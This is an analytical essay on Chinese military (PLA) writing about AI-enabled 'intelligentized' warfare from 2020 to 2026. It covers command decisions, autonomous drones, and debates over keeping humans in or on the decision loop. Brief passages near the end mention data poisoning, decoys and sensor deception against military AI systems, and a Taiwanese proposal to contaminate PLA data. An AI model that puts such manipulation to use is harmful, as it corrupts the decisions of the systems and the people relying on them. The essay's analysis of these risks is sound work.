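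In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for faster "integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization", and the 2021 five-year plan used the same formula. A month after the Committee met, a defence ministry spokesman said that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made major progress in informatization. Chai and Hsieh explain that the PLA combines the three stages because no country can afford to give its whole force the newest equipment. Old and new systems therefore have to work together, and the PLA hopes AI will help to connect them. But they find the core theoretical concepts in PLA Daily, including "controlling intelligence is the essential thing" (制智为要), vague and poorly defined.

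The evidence up to 2025 favours the view that intelligence superiority extends information superiority rather than replacing it. A program cannot find the rocket launcher at the edge of the wood if it receives no photographs, so intelligence superiority needs information superiority first. But a force with excellent communications and a million photographs can still miss the launcher because nobody sorts the photographs in time, a problem that the newer term, "intelligence superiority", describes well.

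### One year of PLA Daily

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, examined every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all. He chose 2023 because it followed Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress. He writes that this report mentioned intelligentization, which the 2017 congress had not. He found that 132 of the articles, or 36 percent, referred to the military use of AI. Many of their writers expected AI to change war in one of four areas.

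| Area | Articles | What the writers expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the battlefield | 10 | Sorting data from sensors and public sources faster than people can |
| Commanders' decisions | 40 | Predicting results, comparing options and drafting plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Surprise attacks, long missions in the deep sea and swarms |
| Influence on the enemy's thinking | 14 | Profiling audiences and producing tailored disinformation |

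The emphasis on decisions closely fits the idea of intelligence superiority. Some writers expected a language model to first answer a commander's questions about past wars, then generate whole operational plans, and finally direct the process from planning through combat. They cited the model's scores in law and biology examinations as support, and suggested that AI might surpass most commanders. These scores were weak evidence about command, because an examination has known answers and no opponent trying to mislead the candidate.

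Takagi also found plenty of caution. Contributors warned that unmanned weapons might escape control, that fast operations could outrun political decisions, and that a language model might answer at random on military subjects missing from its training data. Intercepted messages and reconnaissance images come without labels identifying their contents to a program, and an enemy mixes false data with real data. Some contributors thought people would remain supreme on the battlefield until a technological singularity, the point when machines surpass human intelligence.

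Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the risks, and knows it may be overestimating AI, but continues because it hopes to create a new kind of war in which the old problems matter less. He sums this up with a slogan from the articles, that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. The slogan predates the enthusiasm for language models. Liu Weiqi's lead article on the May 2020 page, about designing informatized war, opened with the slogan's first half.

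One contributor in 2023 compared the problems of conventional war to horse manure in early twentieth-century London, which stopped mattering once cars replaced horses. The analogy omits the enemy, who will keep looking for new ways to deceive an algorithm.

Takagi does not say whether the PLA's hopes are justified, but he recalls one early theory of a new weapon that proved wrong and one that proved right. Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of the 1920s, expected bombing alone to win wars, but no country in the Second World War surrendered solely because of it. Germany began to develop its ideas for armoured warfare while tanks were still primitive, then defeated a French army that had more and better tanks.

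One year of one newspaper can show which hopes and fears the editors allowed into print and roughly how common a subject was. Identifying a trend would require figures for other years. After the 2022 congress, contributors also had a political reason to mention intelligentization, whether or not it was central to their articles. Takagi counts the articles on each expected use but gives no comparable count of the warnings. The optimists and the worriers may have been different people. The claim that the PLA knows the risks and accepts them implies a decision, which a collection of signed articles cannot establish.

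### What Chinese specialists thought was missing

Specialist journals contain more detail about obstacles than PLA Daily does. Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the experts believed the United States was ahead.

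Bresnick's method limits what the articles can prove. Six of his seven pairs of search terms combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so worries about stability were likely to turn up. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. But someone who works on sensors may recommend better ones without thinking the present ones are poor.

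Some of the complaints are specific enough to be persuasive. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that parts of the military still recorded data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units couldn't use it to train their systems. Others shared Kania's concern about training data, because China had not fought a war in more than four decades and its exercises lacked the intensity of combat. Proposed remedies included simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, and help from commercial firms.

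Networks were another weakness. The experts doubted that military links could carry all the video from drones in real time, particularly under jamming. Underwater vehicles could hardly communicate over long distances. Some authors wanted networks that reorganise themselves after losses. Others wanted vehicles that could act alone when the link failed, which makes communications less important but leaves people with less control.

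Few of the articles discussed chips, largely because most appeared before the United States restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China in October 2022. By April 2024, Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* described China's dependence on foreign chips as a real obstacle to its most advanced AI. In October 2025, Mayer still listed restricted access to chips as a constraint, but also cited the Chinese language model DeepSeek as a sign of how far the country's AI research had come. The claim by Tsinghua University authors in Bresnick's sample that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" predates such models, though better civilian models do not by themselves supply combat records or secure radio links.

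The experts' doubts about trust are harder to date because they concern people as well as software. Many worried that AI could not explain its recommendations, and several said that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. An officer who does not understand a recommendation can either spend time checking it or accept it and let the machine decide. In the 2024 article on China's bet on military AI, Bresnick added that the PLA's centralized decision-making might keep it from benefiting fully from such advice.

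## 2026: the Iran war, use in units and the limits set on algorithms

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran gave Chinese advocates of military AI a large, recent war to cite. Liu reports in the South China Morning Post article *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that a PLA Daily commentator called the campaign a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare. The commentary appeared on a Thursday, no later than mid-June 2026.

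The commentator's one important factual claim is that this was the first war to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment. The rest is judgment and advice. The commentator thinks the war proved AI's strategic value, calls its rapid conversion to combat use "inevitable", and urges the PLA to speed up. The main priority is battlefield awareness. Liu mentions "active early warning", meaning systems that identify and track targets in real time, raise alerts and predict what the enemy intends.

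If the commentator is right that the attackers used AI at every stage, the Iran war is better evidence for algorithms than the shrinking OODA times of 1991 to 2020, most of which owed little to AI. But this would not show that they won because of AI, since two air forces far stronger than Iran's could have destroyed a great many targets with human planners alone. To measure what the software added, one would need to know how many targets a staff could process with and without it, and how many identifications were wrong. The commentator also describes AI only on the attackers' side, so the war did not test Li Minghai's idea of a contest between opposing algorithms.

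PLA Daily contributors had reached the same conclusion before the commentary. On 27 January 2026, People's Daily republished a PLA Daily article that treated data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive factors in combat, according to Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*. The article's writer wanted planners to shape future wars instead of reacting to them, which resembles the slogan about designing wars that Takagi found in the 2023 articles.

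### The case for haste

On 25 November, in the Strong Military Forum (强军论坛) column, Zhang Xicheng compared preparation for intelligentized war to a compulsory examination question, and then to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first (抢答题). Zhang wrote that data are becoming "a new type of ammunition" (新型弹药) and algorithms "the key to victory" (制胜之钥), and that a force that falls half a beat behind will find it very hard to catch up.

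In the more sober second half of the article, Zhang Xicheng complains that some units with new intelligent platforms still plan and command with the mindset of mechanized war. An advanced machine is only a technological showpiece (科技摆件) if its data do not connect with anything or if the unit lacks trained people. Even a complete system does not produce combat power until troops have tried it repeatedly against an opponent in realistic training.

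These conditions change which work the PLA would need to hurry. A force can copy a trained program almost at once, as Jia and Wang pointed out, so a lead in algorithms may not last long. Connected data and officers who understand both algorithms and tactics take years to build up. The warning to latecomers is therefore most convincing for this slow work, which buying software quickly does not replace. Xu and Yang called the race Zhang describes a prisoner's dilemma in PLA Daily in 2020, but Zhang treats it only as a reason to go faster.

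### A unit's "data-and-intelligence staff"

In July a PLA Daily reporter visited a software workshop doing this slow work in an unnamed unit. The state broadcaster CNR (2026) republished the report, “数智参谋”的算法升级了 ("The 'data-and-intelligence staff' has upgraded its algorithms"), on 19 July. The team's average age is under 30, and the troops call it their 数智参谋, a play on the word for a staff officer (参谋). A senior engineer surnamed Sima told the reporter that the team used to make calculations about a "torrent of steel" and now had to make them about a torrent of data.

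Much of the report concerns things that went wrong:

| Task | What went wrong | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Showing commanders the battlefield | In an exercise in 2025, drone images and radar signals overwhelmed the system | Rebuilt it to send pictures back in real time |
| Calculating with a large AI model | A model trained on public data was fast, but the coverage area it gave was badly wrong | Retrained it on exercise records and data from the field |
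| Understanding military language | The model misread terms such as "coordination" (协同) and "suppression" (压制) | Taught it to judge the meaning from the context |
| Sending supplies forward | A scheduling system built in a week did not fit what units needed | Studied the work of support troops, then revised the system |

In the 2025 exercise, staff had to export the drone images, convert their format and re-enter them into the system. By the time they could see the enemy clearly, the opportunity had passed. Part of the remedy was to improve data collection and transmission, so a better image-recognition program alone would not have been enough. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy had described a related weakness a few years earlier, when parts of the military still kept records on paper.

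Language errors can arise with words such as 压制, which in ordinary Chinese means to hold down or stifle. For artillery, it means keeping enemy forces from firing or moving, which may require far fewer shells than destroying them. A model that learned the word mainly from civilian texts may propose the wrong attack in a fluent and well-organized plan.

Sima also said that combat data are too secret for the team to adopt a ready-made model. Public data had led to bad answers, and the better data cannot leave the military, so a small team has to do work that a commercial firm could do with many more engineers.

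The report is less specific about successes. CNR's copy describes a field exercise in which data went straight to firing units tens of kilometres away, so they could destroy a target as soon as it was found. The revised supply system produces in minutes a plan that used to take staff officers much longer. In another exercise, a system's target-recognition rate became abnormal, and technicians quickly supplied a new algorithm. In a war, such a fault could appear in many units on the same day, with too few technicians to visit them all.

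Military newspapers often publish stories in which soldiers meet a difficulty and overcome it, so the report may have shaped its accounts of both the faults and the repairs to fit that pattern. The faults are still more credible than the repairs, because specialists had predicted faults of these kinds and the unit has little reason to exaggerate a model's ignorance of basic military terms.

In an accompanying comment, the author writes that the chances of victory depend both on how much data a force has and on whether safe, accurate and efficient algorithms can turn that data into combat power. In this unit, though, the engineers spent much of their effort obtaining suitable data and finding out what the troops needed.

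### Probability in place of certainty

Other contributors placed limits on algorithms more directly. "Military rules before algorithms" (军规先于算法), published on 1 October, argued that a technical advantage does not automatically become an ability to fight, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armed forces also changed their organisation, tactics and command. This is close to the test for a new form of war that Wang, Bai and Yuan proposed in 2019. The contributor thought intelligentized war was only beginning to take shape, seven years after the white paper placed it "on the horizon".

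"A close look at uncertainty in intelligentized command" (透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性), published on 5 November, accepts that technology has made the battlefield much more transparent, but says that uncertainty persists in a less visible form at every link in the chain of command.

For example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the program has correctly identified the rocket launcher at the edge of the wood, a 90 percent chance that the recorded position is accurate, and a 90 percent chance that the launcher has not moved since the photograph. If the three errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The officer may see only a red symbol on a map, which looks just as certain as the symbol for a launcher that someone is watching through binoculars.

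Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng proposed a different response to uncertainty in Military Forum on 24 November. They want commanders to stop looking for a single best plan based on a prediction of the enemy's actions. Instead, they want software to estimate the probability of each enemy action and the downsides and chances of each response. Commanders should then choose the most adaptable plan, even if it is not the best on paper. They call this a move from deterministic reasoning to a "probabilistic game" (概率性博弈).

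Take the attacker who can cross a river at either of two bridges. A program estimates an 80 percent chance that the attack will come in the north. The defender has two plans:

- Concentrate at the northern bridge. This is sure to stop an attack there but fails completely if the attack comes in the south.
- Spread the force. This has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack in the north and a 65 percent chance of stopping one in the south.

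If the estimate is right, concentrating succeeds 80 percent of the time and spreading 73 percent. But if the enemy has staged fuel deliveries in the north to fool the program, and the real chance is even, concentrating succeeds only 50 percent of the time and spreading 70 percent. A cautious commander might give up seven points in the first case to gain twenty in the second.

This is a considerable retreat from Li Minghai's 2019 promise of a victory worked out before the battle starts, and it makes the theory more believable. It also partly answers Hu and Wang's 2020 objection to forecasting battles by computer.

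Zhang and Meng are too confident about the estimates themselves, however. They expect the advantage to go to the side that produces a more precise probability distribution and stays calmer when placing its forces. A figure of 80 percent can be precise and still wrong, especially when the enemy has supplied some of the data. Zhang and Meng want software to assess how reliable and current each piece of information is, which should catch careless deception, but a patient enemy could spend weeks building a false pattern from reports that each look reliable.

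### Who decides, and when

In the same article, Zhang and Meng write that understanding in war, once the work of an individual human brain, is becoming the work of a merged human-machine entity (人机融合体). In older wars, information moved up the chain of command until a senior officer made a judgment. Now software can connect huge amounts of data in seconds or less, and might even identify an opposing commander's habits from intercepted communications. They sum up the division of labour as "humans qualify, machines quantify" (人脑定性、机器定量).

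Yang Lan had taken a more traditional position in PLA Daily on 20 October. Yang wrote that machine intelligence is always a tool that assists and carries out orders. In this view, people set the objectives, approve the final plan, control the strategic tempo and take the major risks. In between, the machine compares plans, sorts data and gives warnings. Yang summarized this as people setting the direction, machines running the projections and people deciding (人定方向、机器推演、人做决断).

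The two articles differ very little on the largest decisions, although Zhang and Meng seem at first to give judgment to a hybrid while the other article keeps it for people. Zhang and Meng also leave strategic judgment, the weighing of values and creative thinking to humans, and in their examples a human commander still places forces and chooses between plans.

The writers disagree more about where good ideas come from. Yang regards creative planning as human work that depends on experience and values. Zhang and Meng expect new ideas to emerge from an exchange between commander and machine, in which the machine's output may contradict the commander's intuition or include a plan the commander never considered. They conclude that advantage will depend less on who has more experience than on who has the better system for understanding the war. On this view, an experienced officer who distrusts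 a machine's recommendation would have weaker grounds for rejecting it, although Zhang and Meng do not say that the recommendation should prevail.

Responsibility is a better place to draw the line than creativity, since AI systems already produce original solutions to hard technical problems. On 3 December, in "How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms" (作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战), a contributor acknowledged that algorithms are fast, recognise patterns and can handle a lot of information. Understanding complicated situations, making value judgements and bearing ultimate responsibility were among the tasks the contributor reserved for people. A superior can dismiss or punish an officer for a reckless attack but cannot do the same to half of a merged human-machine entity.

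Speed creates a deeper conflict with human control, even within Yang's own article. Yang wants software to detect where a plan no longer fits the battle and adjust it within minutes or seconds. The software could change tactical details but not the strategic limits, main objectives or overall layout. No commander can study and approve changes that arrive every few seconds. In practice, the software would make many of the decisions within the plan, although people would keep the final decision on the plan itself.

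Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng accept this openly in their article of 12 November. They want command to concentrate on writing rules in advance, including rules of engagement and limits on authority. Many "micro decision centres" (微决策中心) would then observe, decide and act within those rules. People would move from approving each step "in the loop" to supervising "on the loop", and perhaps eventually to being "out of the loop". They would still design the rules and have the final say.

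Suppose an officer approves a rule in the morning that a drone may attack any rocket launcher that fires from inside a marked area. In the afternoon a drone finds a launcher and destroys it in 40 seconds. A person remained in charge by Sheng and colleagues' reasoning, because an officer set the limits. But no person checked whether civilians had stopped beside the launcher, and the drone would have checked only if the rule required this and the drone could recognise civilians.

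Sheng and colleagues know that this is dangerous. They warn that an error at one point could spread through a connected system and make it collapse, and that nobody may be able to say who was responsible for a machine's abnormal behaviour. They propose human checks at some points in the chain and an automatic return to human judgment whenever the system has low confidence. The automatic return works for a blurred photograph but fails against a good decoy, because the system may be highly confident that the decoy is real.

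The contributors also differ over how much freedom to give the parts of a force. Zhang and Meng describe soldiers, drones and command posts as a "wise group" (智慧群体) that replaces a central brain. If the enemy destroys a headquarters, the remaining members share information and keep the basic cycle of understanding going. An article on "flexible command" (柔性指挥), published on 18 October, also calls for authority to shift as conditions change, but only if command remains centralised and unified.

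The two ideas can coexist while communications work, because headquarters can delegate authority and take it back. Under heavy jamming, a cut-off unit has to wait, follow rules it received earlier, or act on its own judgment. Waiting preserves central control but slows the unit down. The rules proposed by Sheng and colleagues are a compromise, but they work only for situations that someone foresaw.

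Sheng and colleagues also divide the adoption of AI into three stages, which helps connect these arguments to the older one about whether AI creates a new form of war. In the first stage, AI improves parts of the existing force without changing its structure, as in Jia and Wang's description of AI as an enabler. The second stage rebuilds the structure, and in the third the force learns and adapts largely by itself. The July report describes a unit in the first stage. Much of the disagreement over who decides concerns the second and third stages, which helps explain why firm promises of human control can appear beside predictions that people may no longer be part of the decision loop.

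### The present use of 制智权

In February 2020, Li and Zhao wrote in PLA Daily that 制智权 was the key support for winning intelligentized war. The term does not appear in any of four full-length articles from autumn 2026, by Yang; Sheng and colleagues; Zhang and Meng; and Zhang Xicheng. All four discuss algorithms and advantage in war at length, and the first three use the kind of theoretical language in which one would expect to find the term.

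Four articles are too few to show that PLA Daily has dropped the term. Its use was never universal, as Xu and Fu's 2019 list showed. A contributor may also avoid a word because of personal taste or an editor's preference.

The terms that replace it are milder. Zhang and Meng write of "cognitive advantage" (认知优势), which resembles 智能优势, the term Ren and Jing used in 2018 for a mere lead. Sheng and colleagues write of seizing the initiative on the battlefield (战场主动权) and of "using intelligence to overcome intelligence" (以智克智). The last phrase keeps the idea of a contest between thinking systems.

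The emphasis has changed along with the wording, and the autumn articles focus more on improving one's own thinking than on obstructing the enemy's. They present data poisoning and sensor deception mainly as dangers to the PLA's own systems, although a force could also use both against an enemy.

The older vocabulary remains in use outside China. Chang Chih-wei (張志威) writes in Taiwan's navy journal that the PLA builds its war games around data and the "algorithm game", the term Li Minghai used in 2019. Chang says two PLA decision systems, War Skull (戰顱) and Prophet (先知), can fill gaps in the picture of a battle and so expose forces that Taiwan is trying to hide. Chang recommends, among other measures, that Taiwan's navy contaminate the PLA's data and use tactical deception to defeat its software.
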